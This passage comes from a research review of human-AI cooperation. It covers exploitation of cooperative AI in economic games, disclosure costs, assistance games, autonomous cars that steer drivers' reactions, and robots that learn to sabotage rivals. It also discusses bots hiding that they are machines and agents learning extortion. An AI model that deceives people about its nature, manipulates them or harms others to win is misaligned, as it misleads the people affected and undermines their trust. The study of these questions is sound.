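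Several players said they felt guilty about how easy the prosocial agents were to rob. One of them admitted stealing coins from such an agent, evidently despite the guilt. The study had no human co-players, so it cannot show whether players would have treated a human better.

Children also take account of how a machine has treated someone else. In *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*, Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 116 children aged 8 to 10 in a Stag Hunt played with LEGO bricks. Each child first watched a robot play with another child, whom the researchers had privately told to cooperate. The child then played with the robot and could risk three bricks to try to gain two more. Of the children who had seen the robot cooperate, 81% took the risk, compared with 36% of those who had seen it defect.

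The researchers used these rates to simulate robots that learn from playing with one child after another. A robot that keeps its three bricks always has three, while one that cooperates ends up with five if the child cooperates too and none otherwise. Cooperating therefore does better on average if more than 60% of children cooperate in return. If 81% do so after seeing the robot cooperate, it averages 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 bricks. Two of the three simple learning algorithms they tested learned to cooperate, while the third needed a larger bonus for mutual cooperation.

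Because the game is a Stag Hunt, this experiment measures trust: the children had nothing to gain from exploiting a cooperative robot.

### Exploiting a machine that cooperates

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested two explanations for why people might cooperate less with AI than with humans when they can gain by exploiting their partner. People might expect AI to be selfish, or they might exploit it because they expect it to cooperate.

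In the study's Trust game, the first player can end the game, giving each player 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can choose 70 points each, or 100 for itself and none for the first player. Each point was worth $0.02. Each participant played one game, once, and knew whether their co-player was a person or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people did in the same role. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

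| Game | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |

Before the game, 83% of second players facing the AI expected it to cooperate, compared with 79% of those facing a person. When they chose, those facing the AI knew it had cooperated, so distrust doesn't explain the drop in cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, a player could finish ahead of a cooperating AI by defecting, but would get 50 points instead of 100. Few people did this, and the rate did not differ statistically significantly between human and AI co-players, so a wish to beat the machine doesn't explain the drop either.

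In another game, the co-player was unmistakably kind, taking a risk that could only benefit the first player. The first player could then split four stars evenly or take them all. First players split them 43% of the time when the co-player was a person and 22% of the time when it was an AI. Those who took everything felt less guilty if the co-player was an AI.

These participants could defend their behaviour by saying that a program has no use for money, and Karpus and colleagues accept that exploiting a machine with no feelings may be rational. In further rounds of the Trust game, the researchers told some people that the AI was earning money for the institution it represented, and people still exploited it. They did not test whether people would hold back if a particular person stood to lose money.

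This behaviour is not universal. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. The researchers had again predicted exploitation. Second players in the Trust game cooperated 66% of the time with people and 56% with AI. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rates were 41% with people and 42% with AI. People who had exploited an AI rated their guilt, on a scale from 0 to 6, at an average of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States.

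Neither difference in Japan was statistically significant, although the samples were too small to rule out a moderate difference in the Trust game. The contrast between the countries was clear for second players in the Trust game, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

People can also cooperate about as often with machines as with humans, but defect for different reasons. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) asked 402 people to play the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI, and to predict each partner's choice. Participants cooperated with 52% of partners labelled human and 49% of those labelled AI, which was not a significant difference. But 40.6% of defections against AI came from people who expected their partner to cooperate, compared with 29.5% of defections against humans.

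By those figures, people exploited an expected cooperator in about 21% of choices with AI and 14% with humans. In about 30% of choices with AI and 34% with humans, they defected because they expected the partner to defect. People trusted the AI slightly more, which partly offset their greater exploitation of it. The partner's gender label affected cooperation more than the AI label did. People cooperated in 59% of choices with partners labelled female and 40% with those labelled male.

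### What disclosure costs

Some designers might respond by not telling people that they are dealing with a machine. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of disclosure by having 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. About half played with another person and half with S++, the strategy-choosing algorithm described earlier. In each group, the researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and misled the others.

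This design separates the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of the label. Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bot and 41% with people, mainly because cooperation between people declined over time. Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, whether or not it was one. The effect was not significant in the first round but was in the second and third, and the gap lasted throughout the game.

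The bot did better than a person when it passed for one, but lost that advantage when it disclosed that it was a bot. By the end, the disclosed bot had drawn level with human pairs, but only because cooperation within those pairs had deteriorated. The researchers gave another 190 people an honest hint that treating the bot like a human leads to better results, but it made essentially no difference.

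The bot also adapted to this treatment. Its aspiration level started at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, but fell when it played with people and fell further when they knew it was a bot. At lower levels, S++ is less likely to try for mutual cooperation, so people's reluctance to cooperate with a machine can make the machine less cooperative.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, also found that what people were told about their opponent's identity affected how much they cooperated. Thirty people played three 50-round games against what they believed were a person, a rule-based program and a language model. All three opponents were GPT-4 Turbo. With so few participants, the size of the effect is uncertain.

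### One machine in a group of people

The label had no detectable effect when the machine was one member of a group. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) placed 236 people in groups of three people and one bot. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared account. The account grew by half and was split equally among the four players, so a player got back only 0.375 of each token they contributed.

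The researchers told some groups that the fourth player, a bot, was human and told others that it was an AI. They separately varied whether the bot contributed everything, contributed nothing or matched the group's previous average. Average contributions in the human-label and AI-label groups differed by only 0.4 tokens, and a statistical test that the researchers had not planned in advance ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens. The label also did not affect whether people cooperated in a single Prisoner's Dilemma afterwards.

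The bot's strategy made no reliable difference either. People contributed about as much with a bot that gave nothing as with one that gave everything. Players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what any one member had done and had little reason to react to that member's label. Mutzner and colleagues accept this limit and contrast their result with a 2025 study by Makovi and colleagues, in which participants believed all their partners were machines. Cooperation was lower there, and punishment closed the gap only when combined with rewards.

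The bot that gave everything also did less good than some earlier work would suggest. In Mutzner and colleagues' groups, one player in four was an unconditional cooperator, but contributions still declined. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which players that always cooperated helped sustain cooperation among more selfish people, and models in which a small fraction of such agents is enough, though this depends on how the rest of the population adapts.

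### Talking to a language model first

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that people will cooperate with a partner they know is a machine. In this laboratory experiment, 234 people played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. The payoffs were 37 for defecting against a cooperator, 30 for mutual cooperation, 17 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Three groups played with GPT-5.2 and knew it was an AI, while a fourth played with other participants.

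| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | before the first round of each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | before every round | 85% |
| Another participant | before every round | about 77% |

A single conversation before each game produced almost all of chat's effect on cooperation. The AI opened by cooperating in at least nine out of ten games in every treatment, with or without chat, so the change came from people's own choices. With chat, people cooperated with the AI at least as much as with another person. Cooperation was about eight points higher with the AI, but this difference was of borderline statistical significance and was not reliable in the last three games.

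Even a person who feels no goodwill towards the AI should cooperate in this game if they believe it will retaliate. Defecting against a cooperator gains 7 points immediately, but if the partner then defects until the end, each later round earns 17 points instead of 30. The game lasts four more rounds on average, so the expected loss is 4 × 13 = 52 points. Talking to the AI before the game is a good way to find out whether it will retaliate, since it often explained how it would respond to defection.

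Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies people used. When people could chat before every round, the best estimate was that 40% cooperated unconditionally with the AI, compared with 15% with a person. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy with people and absent with the AI. But these strategies differ only after someone has defected, and only 16% of the rounds with the AI came after a defection. The estimates are therefore weak evidence of how people would treat an AI that had defected.

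The chat comparison also has a weakness, because the students who chatted with the AI were in Lancaster, while the human pairs and the students who played the AI without chat were in Birmingham. A difference between two groups of British students is unlikely to explain the 35-point gap, but it could explain some of the eight-point gap.

### Why the findings conflict

Researchers call lower cooperation with machines than with people the "machine penalty". The table shows how much it varies.

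| Study | Situation | Human partner | Machine partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpus and colleagues, US | Trust, second player, one game | 75% | 34% |
| Karpus and colleagues, Japan | Trust, second player, one game | 66% | 56% |
| Bazazi and colleagues | Prisoner's Dilemma, labels only | 52% | 49% |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | Prisoner's Dilemma, 50 rounds | about 10 points higher | about 10 points lower |
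| Mutzner and colleagues | Group fund, only totals visible | no detectable difference | no detectable difference |
| Anwar and Georgalos | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with chat | about 77% | 85% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each game allows people to do. The second player in a Trust game already knows that the partner has cooperated and will never meet it again, so only a sense of obligation gives that player a reason not to take the extra 30 points. In a repeated game, self-interest also gives people a reason to cooperate. In a group where people see only totals, nobody can single out the machine.

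*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, a review by Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), distinguishes responding to what a partner does from feeling obliged to return its cooperation. The one-shot games show that many Americans feel less obliged towards a machine, but the experiment with chat shows that people can still cooperate with one at a high rate. These findings are compatible because people may cooperate with a machine out of prudence and exploit it as soon as doing so is safe.

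Repetition alone doesn't remove the penalty, as Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' 50-round games show. Communication may have made the difference in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, where chat increased cooperation with an AI and no penalty was visible once people could chat. But they had no human pairs playing without chat, so it's unclear whether two silent people would have cooperated at a higher rate than the 49% seen with a silent AI. The experiment therefore doesn't show that chat removed a penalty that would otherwise have existed.

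The machines differed as well. S++ was an unfamiliar algorithm that could not speak, and the AI in the one-shot games was a program that copied human cooperation rates. GPT-5.2 could discuss the game fluently with students who had probably used similar systems. Attitudes may also have changed between 2019 and 2026, but none of these experiments used the same test in both years.

The size of the stakes is another possible cause, but none of these studies varied it within the same game. Players could earn a bonus of up to $2 in the American one-shot games, while participants in the GPT-5.2 experiment earned an average of nearly £10 beyond their fee. Who bears the loss may matter more. In the experiments with AI partners, exploiting the machine usually took nothing from an identifiable person, whereas an agent working for a customer or patient would pass its losses on to that person.

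### Cooperate, retaliate or conceal

In the Trust game, an AI that always cooperates can earn less than one that never does. An AI playing first can end the game and keep 30 points, or cooperate and get 70 if the second player reciprocates and nothing otherwise. If 34% of second players reciprocate, cooperating averages 0.34 × 70 = 24 points, so the AI would do better to end the game. At the 56% rate measured in Japan, cooperating would average 39. Cooperating earns more on average only if more than 43% of people reciprocate, and a designer cannot assume that a rate measured in one country will hold in another.

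Karpus and colleagues warn that people may find AI easier to exploit if companies and legislators tell everyone it will always be benevolent. Ophelia Deroy, the senior author, says in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that people will use a robot selfishly if they realise it will be "cooperative no matter what". Drivers are similarly tempted to take advantage of an automated car if they know it will always give way.

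An agent that stops cooperating with people who defect removes much of this temptation, but it can also harm them. When GPT-5.2 played without chat, people defected first in almost every game where cooperation broke down. The AI then punished them for 2.4 rounds on average, longer than people punished it. Each player gets 13 fewer points in a round of mutual defection than in a round of mutual cooperation. Someone who defected by mistake and then cooperates to make amends gets even less, scoring 0 in each round that the AI still defects.

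When players could chat before every round, they carried out only half of their threats to punish. Anwar and Georgalos attribute this to the participants, but the figure includes the AI's threats. People made only about 14 of the roughly 560 threats in that treatment, so most of the empty ones must have come from the AI. An agent that doesn't carry out its threats may deter some people at first, but others will learn to ignore it. One that always follows through may punish people who have misunderstood. An agent trained only to maximise its own payoff may also learn extortion, as some of the agents described earlier did.

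Hiding that the bot is a machine recovers the ten points that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' bot lost when people were told what it was, without any punishment. But this deceives people, and asking for their consent would reveal the machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that the public could agree in advance on when machines may pass as human. They compare this with orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, though they consider hidden bots harder to justify. A jury knows that the screen is there and why, whereas a person who takes a bot for a human doesn't know that anything is hidden. Karpus and colleagues add that people who can no longer tell humans from machines may start to exploit other humans more.

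An agent that discloses what it is, says how it will respond to defection and then does so would avoid the deception. The GPT-5.2 results are encouraging because people knew they were talking to an AI and still cooperated in 84% of rounds. Anwar and Georgalos also cite work by Niszczota and colleagues in which communication increased cooperation with language models in one-shot games, where retaliation is impossible. None of these experiments tested whether people would keep their word to an AI in what they know is the last round of a long relationship, when the money at stake belongs to someone else.

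## Robots and vehicles among people

A robot in a kitchen or a self-driving car at a junction has to infer from people's movements what they want, whereas participants in economic games can read the payoffs from a table. If the robot or car guesses wrong, it can injure someone. The simplest case is a robot whose only purpose is to help one person.

### One reward, known only to the person

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a fully cooperative design, now usually called an assistance game. It is a Markov game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and learns more from what the person does.

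In an assistance game, the robot always aims to maximize the person's reward, which avoids two problems with simpler designs. First, a designer who writes the reward by hand may write the wrong one. For example, a vacuum robot rewarded for every bit of dirt it cleans up does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Second, inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a person's behaviour, but a robot that adopted a coffee drinker's reward as its own might learn to get coffee for itself in the morning. In an assistance game, it would learn to bring the person coffee.

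The person also has a reason to teach. In an example from the paper, the person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. At first, the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose θ is really 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples:

| The person makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
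|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Making one of each loses the person 0.02 now but gains 4.10 later, because the robot would take two staples as a sign of a strong preference that the person doesn't have. With the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Designers should therefore expect experienced users to give demonstrations meant to teach the robot. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards, demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the reward than demonstrations that went straight for the highest reward.

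Both players in that test were programs. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games that also works when the person doesn't act perfectly rationally. But the best pair of policies depends on the person and robot having coordinated beforehand. Otherwise, each has to guess what the other will do, and a robot that doesn't know the person is teaching it may misinterpret the person's actions.

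The robot also gives other people's interests only as much weight as its owner does. If the owner doesn't mind waking the neighbours at five in the morning, the robot has no reason to avoid it.

### Several people, one robot

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extended the design to a robot that serves several people and tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. The robot still cooperates fully with the group, but its users now compete with each other for influence over it.

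Suppose two housemates each cook a stew to show a robot how much chilli they like, and the robot uses the average. One wants 6 chillies and the other wants 2, so honest demonstrations lead to 4. If the first housemate puts in 10, the average rises to 6, as that housemate wanted. The second housemate's best reply is to use none, and the first can then restore the average to 6 by using 12. Fickinger and colleagues show that a person can quickly calculate the most useful exaggeration against a common family of algorithms that learn by matching demonstrations in this way.

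A cleverer way of combining demonstrations won't solve the problem in general. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that any rule will sometimes give someone a reason to misrepresent their wishes, unless it considers only two possible outcomes, leaves the choice to a single person, or is a random mixture of such rules. Auction designers avoid this problem by charging participants for the effect of their choices on everyone else. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), an earlier paper with the same main title, mentions such payments, but they require users who are willing to pay.

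As a remedy, Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot learn from work that has real consequences for the person doing it. A housemate who has to eat the ten-chilli stew has a reason not to cook it. The researchers prove that honesty is always best if these direct consequences matter enough compared with what the robot does later. With whole-number rewards from 0 to 10, the direct consequences would have to count more than ten times as much, which is a demanding condition if the robot is useful mostly for its later work. A smaller weight still helps. In a vote by three people on three options, giving the direct consequences equal weight cut the share of possible preferences open to manipulation from a third to a ninth.

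People can teach a learning agent to behave badly when they lose nothing by doing so. In 2016, pranksters fed extreme messages to Microsoft's chatbot Tay and taught it to make racist comments in less than 24 hours, though the company had wanted it to talk like a normal person.

### Planning on a driver's reaction

Drivers who meet on a road have different destinations and do not share a robot. At a merge or a crossing, one of them has to wait.

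Autonomous cars traditionally treated other vehicles as moving obstacles, predicting each vehicle's path and planning to stay out of its way. According to Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, this approach is physically safe but makes the cars defensive and hard for others to understand. It also ignores how drivers react to the car. For example, a car waiting to join a busy lane detects no gap, although one might open if it started to move over.

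Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, included the reaction in the plan. Let x be the current situation, u_R the robot car's planned actions and u_H the human driver's. The car assumes that the driver will respond with

$$u_H^*(x,u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H}R_H(x,u_R,u_H)$$

and chooses its own actions accordingly:

$$u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R}R_R\bigl(x,u_R,u_H^*(x,u_R)\bigr)$$

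The researchers estimated the human reward R_H by inverse reinforcement learning. The car used several signals that they had not programmed. It merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, and it blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly to get the other driver to go first. A user study suggested that the car could produce such reactions in people.

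The calculation is similar to the one LOLA agents make, except that the car tries to change what a driver does in the next few seconds, not what the driver learns. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview of this work, describes the interaction as a game in which the car leads and the driver follows. Leading is an advantage in any game resembling Chicken.

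A simplified merge shows the benefit and the danger of relying on another driver to brake. Suppose the car gains 3 by merging if the driver behind brakes, and 0 by waiting. The driver loses 1 by braking, and each of them loses 100 in a crash. An attentive driver will brake, so the car merges and the driver takes the small loss. But if the driver has a probability p of looking at a phone and not braking, the expected value of merging for the car is 3(1 − p) − 100p, which is positive only if p is below about 3%. A planner that assumes a nearly ideal driver leaves out the chance of distraction.

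A car can reduce the danger by first testing how the driver reacts. The team's later work adds a reward for reducing the car's uncertainty about the driver, so a small movement can be worthwhile just to see the response.

The designer can also use the formula to set how much the driver's inconvenience counts. In the studies above, the car maximised its own reward. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (Bansal, 2018) describes a planner with an adjustable "selfishness factor". Twenty-one people drove on a simulated two-lane highway where they and the autonomous car each had to move into the other's lane. Of six settings, one that balanced the two rewards allowed both vehicles to merge faster. Considering the driver did not slow the car here, but each vehicle was blocking the other, so both stood to gain from quickly settling which would go first.

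### Estimating how considerate a driver is

Some drivers open a gap and others close it. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, describe this difference by the driver's SVO, treated as a weight on the other vehicle's reward. The car estimates it while driving:

1. For a range of possible SVO angles, it calculates how a driver with each angle would move.
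2. It compares these predictions with the driver's actual path and gives the closest matches the highest probability.
3. It uses the estimate to predict what the driver will do next and to plan its own path.

Neither vehicle leads in this model. The car looks for a Nash equilibrium between the vehicles' paths.

The researchers tested the predictions on recordings of 92 merges on US Highway 101 in California. The baseline method assumed that other vehicles would stay in their lanes.

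| Model of the other drivers | Prediction error (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|
| Keep to their lanes | 1.00 |
| Selfish players | 0.95 |
| Best fixed SVO for each encounter | 0.82 |
| SVO estimated moment by moment | 0.75 |

Most of the 25% improvement therefore came from allowing for different degrees of selfishness, and relatively little from treating traffic as a game.

The angle is a useful summary of what a driver is doing now, but weaker evidence of what the same driver would do elsewhere. In one recorded merge, the driver in the main lane at first left no room and looked selfish, dropped back a few seconds later and looked considerate, then closed the gap and looked selfish again. Merging drivers also came out as more competitive than drivers already in the lane (p < 0.002), but anyone whose lane is about to end has to push in, whatever their personality.

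The estimate is also least reliable before the vehicles begin to affect each other. In a simulated merge with a very considerate driver, set to 80°, the car's estimate was vague at first, came close to the true value only as the car neared the end of its lane, and became less accurate again after the merge. A car may therefore have to begin a manoeuvre before it has a reliable estimate of whether the other driver will cooperate.

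### One goes, the other waits

If everyone at a crossing is considerate, they may all stand still. Yang, Liu and colleagues studied this with a simple computer game in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (2026). One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and their paths crossed. Both started with 50 points and lost some whenever they changed speed. The first to cross gained 50 points. A collision wiped out both scores and deducted 100 points from the vehicle's player and 150 from the pedestrian's.

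The 96 participants played in groups of three, with a program as the fourth player, and never knew who they were facing. This produced 3,456 encounters between people, each lasting about six seconds. In the best ones, one player kept a steady speed and let the other accelerate through. In worse ones, both sped up before one or both braked. Collisions happened when neither gave way.

The researchers identified three features of successful encounters:

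- **Predictability:** it became clear early on who would go first.
- **Complementary priorities:** the two players' SVO angles added up to about 90°.
- **Respect for advantages:** the player with the better starting position or speed usually went first.

The angles in this study come entirely from movement. Each player's angle compares the other's progress with the player's own progress and current speed. Multiplying the tangents of the two angles cancels the progress terms and leaves

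$$\tan\theta_1\cdot\tan\theta_2=e^{-(d_1+d_2)}$$

where d is how far a player's current speed, after scaling, is above the human average. The angles add up to 90° when d₁ + d₂ = 0, so that one player is as much faster than average as the other is slower. If both race, the sum falls below 90°, and if both hold back, it rises above. In the best encounters it reached 90° quickly, while before collisions it stayed below.

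The 90° rule alone can't determine who crosses first. Two players who both move at exactly average speed also add up to 90°, and they may be about to collide. They need another basis for deciding who goes first, such as which player has the better starting position. When the researchers paired identical programs with each other, those without the rule about advantages scored lower because they had no way to decide which copy should go and which should wait.

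Designers may need to keep that rule out of cars on real roads, even if it predicts human behaviour well. Vehicles tended to go first even from equal starting positions, and the researchers count the pedestrian's larger penalty for a collision as an advantage for the vehicle. A car that copied this norm would take priority over people because they have more to lose in a crash, whereas traffic law often requires cars to give way to pedestrians at crossings.

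### Language models at the crossing

Yang and colleagues then tested five language models, which they chose partly because they are small: GPT-5.4-Mini, Llama-4-Maverick, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each model took over one player's role for two seconds at each of 6,924 points in the recorded games. A neural network trained on human games estimated the chance of a collision and the chance that the model would cross first.

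When given only a description of the task, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama made collisions more likely than people did, but they did not cross first more often. Doubao made both outcomes more likely, and GPT made both less likely. Asking the models to work out the other player's intentions before acting did not reliably help. Telling them to put safety before crossing first reduced collisions, but the models gave way too often. Describing the three features of successful encounters worked best overall. With this prompt, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama caused fewer estimated collisions than people and crossed first about as often.

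The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small, fast networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under each set of instructions. People then played against these networks. In the table, the joint score under the best instructions is set at 100, and the other scores are calculated from the reported differences.

| Players | Joint score |
|---|---|
| Person and network, three features | 100 |
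| Person and network, safety first | 89 |
| Two people | 70 |
| Person and network, work out intentions | 66 |
| Person and network, task description only | a little over 25 |

The cautious version looks much better here than in the recorded games. It outscored pairs of people, and its own score was only about a tenth lower than the best version's. The scoring explains much of this. A collision loses the pair 250 points, while the most they can earn together is 150, so avoiding collisions matters far more than deciding who goes first. Excessive caution would presumably do worse in a game with a smaller penalty for collisions.

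Copying people directly was less successful. Networks trained only on the best human encounters did worse than networks trained on a wider range. Their training data contained no crossings that went wrong, so they hadn't learned to recover when one did. The two-second tests were also limited because the recorded player could not react to anything the model did.

### Competing within limits

Some robots are meant to compete, and their designers have to decide which ways of winning are acceptable. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, a Sony AI program that had to learn acceptable ways of winning in a video game that closely simulates motor racing. Racing rules forbid causing collisions, but human stewards decide who was to blame, and drivers expect a degree of sportsmanship that no rule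 defines precisely.

The researchers rewarded Sophy for progress around the track and for overtaking. They penalized any collision, whoever was at fault, and added further penalties for hitting a car from behind or making other unsporting contact. They had to balance the penalties carefully, since a driver who avoids all risk of contact is easy to push aside. In a team event against four of the world's best players in July 2021, Sophy lost by 86 points to 70. An improved version won the rematch that October by 104 to 52.

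Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) included no such penalties in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*. Their robots are small vehicles that carry hollow blocks and folding ramps. Two teams each tried to build a two-storey structure, but there was one block too few for both to finish. The robots earned rewards for building, and a win for one team counted as a loss for the other. The researchers paused training for whichever team was ahead until the other had learned to beat it.

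The robots learned to interfere with their rivals. One drove into the other team's area and raised a block to stop that team from finishing, a tactic that also appeared when physical robots played. Another took a block from the rival team's structure and used it to complete its own team's.

Neither tactic broke a rule. The software prevented many actions, such as leaving a block in a direction the vehicle couldn't physically drive, but it allowed vehicles to take an opponent's block. In a zero-sum game, harming the other team is as good as helping one's own. No people took part, and in a contest between robots such tactics may be what the designer wants. On a shared building site, though, two contractors' robots with the same rewards could dismantle each other's work. Sophy's penalties limited its conduct without making its opponents' success one of its goals. Such limits may be enough when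 a designer can list the unacceptable actions in advance.

### Steering people into revealing their goals

Helpers and opponents both benefit from knowing what someone is trying to do. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) uses one method for both. The robot has a list of possible goals and a set of ways a person might pursue each one. It looks for "critical decision points", situations where people with different goals would do different things next.

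Suppose a person is making either a salad or a stew, and the robot considers the two equally likely. Both dishes need an onion, so the robot learns nothing about which dish it is from watching the person fetch one. But if 90% of people making stew would now put the kale in the pan, and only 10% of people making salad would, seeing the person do so raises the robot's probability of stew from 50% to 90%.

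The robot looks a few moves ahead and scores each possible future on how well it serves the task and how much the next human action would reveal about the person's goal. In the kitchen, it favors actions that suit many recipes, such as fetching ingredients they share. This leaves the person to make the choices that distinguish one dish from another, and the robot's work is useful even if it has guessed the wrong dish.

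In simulations with 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average, the method added 0.7 unnecessary steps. A method that chose actions mainly to gain information added 7.0, and one that acted on its current best guess added 11.0. These two methods often committed to the wrong dish early.

In the second task, two wheeled robots played hide-and-seek, one of them under human control. The seeker first let the hider see it, which made the hider turn away towards a decision point. The seeker then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went. In trials with physical robots, it caught the hider in 27 steps on average. Exploring at random took 39 more steps, and simply chasing the hider took 24 more.

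The simulated and real people in these tests were unusually cooperative. The simulated humans followed known strategies, and one of the researchers played the human role in the physical trials. The method also assumes that the person acts rationally and never changes goal. A real hider who understood the method could make a misleading turn at the decision point.

The helper and the opponent use the same method and differ only in their task score. The cook benefits when the robot learns the recipe, and in an assistance game would teach it, while the hider loses when the seeker learns where it is going. A person who sees a robot fetch a spoon, or a sales agent present three products in a certain order, can't tell from the action alone whether the machine is using what it infers about them to help or to compete. A robot's skill at reading people is therefore no evidence that it is helping them,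 and a designer who improves that skill for a helper also improves it for an opponent.

### Too timid and too bold

A robot can also fail by never taking its turn. If it predicts where everyone might go and avoids all those places, it finds no path through a dense crowd and stops. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Schwarting and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for a car turning left across heavy traffic. The junction may never clear completely, so the car has to predict which oncoming driver will slow down. In their simulation, the car waited for two selfish drivers to pass and turned in front of a third, who gave way.

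Stopping isn't always safe, either. In a 2018 analysis of Californian crashes involving autonomous vehicles, which Schwarting and colleagues cite, a human driver had hit the autonomous vehicle from behind in 57% of cases. MIT CSAIL's *Predicting people's driving personalities* suggests that impatience with cautious cars may be the reason. The figure alone can't establish that, because test cars spent much of their time in slow city traffic, where rear-end collisions are common anyway. The figure also doesn't measure how much safer the cars' caution made other encounters.

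A car's caution also invites people to exploit it, as they exploited a cooperative AI in Karpus and colleagues' games. A driver who cuts in front of a cautious car will probably never meet it again, so the car can't retaliate at the next encounter, as it would under tit-for-tat. The cars in a fleet could in principle share a reputation for refusing to yield, but to earn it they would have to refuse in real traffic, with passengers inside.

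Robotaxi companies have moved away from the most cautious driving style. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), the Wall Street Journal described cars that had become quicker to change lanes and to claim their turn. A Waymo manager said that the company wanted the cars to be "confidently assertive", and that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco's busy streets. This fits the argument that a car which always gives way holds up traffic, but it is the company's account and doesn't measure how the change affected other road users.

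Cars can also fail to give way where they must. In Austin, Texas, the school district reported at least 19 cases in the autumn of 2025 in which Waymo cars illegally passed school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo recalled its software that December. The cars may simply have misread the situation, so these cases don't show that the more assertive style was to blame. They do show that assertiveness has to depend on the setting, since the law requires cars to wait for a stopped school bus and leaves nothing to negotiate.

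### Assistance that weakens reciprocity

A machine that prevents collisions can change how people treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (2023), Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis had 150 pairs of people steer small robotic vehicles over the internet. The vehicles were in each other's way, so someone had to yield. Over repeated encounters, a pair could develop reciprocity, with each person making concessions in return for the other's.

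Some participants had automatic braking, which stopped the vehicle before a collision, and others had automatic steering, which moved it out of the way. Automatic braking made people more willing to give way, but automatic steering prevented reciprocity from emerging, and people pursued their own interests. This effect lasted after the researchers switched the assistance off. Letting people send messages helped pairs without automatic steering make mutual concessions, but pairs with automatic steering rarely sent any.

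Shirado and colleagues think the difference lies in whether the system supports people's decisions or replaces them. After an automatic stop, two drivers still have to agree on who goes first. With automatic steering, they don't have to agree, so neither makes a concession that the other could return. People driving small vehicles remotely risk much less than people on a road, and the experiment tested pairs of drivers rather than traffic with many vehicles. Even so, the lasting effect matters for evaluating driver assistance, because a system could reduce collisions while it is on and still leave drivers less willing to cooperate when it is off. Engineers who count only collisions during use would miss this.

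## Agents that act for different people

People hand whole tasks to software agents, which book appointments, place orders and change shared code. When one person's agent meets another's, each person's result depends on both agents, and neither person takes part in the encounter. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models this situation and separates the ways it can go wrong.

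### Two obedient cars

In a delegation game, each principal leaves every decision to one agent. The game has two tables for the same actions, one showing the rewards that the agents pursue and the other showing the payoffs that their principals receive. A control problem arises when an agent doesn't act as its principal would wish. A cooperation problem arises when the agents work badly together, even if each does exactly what its principal wants.

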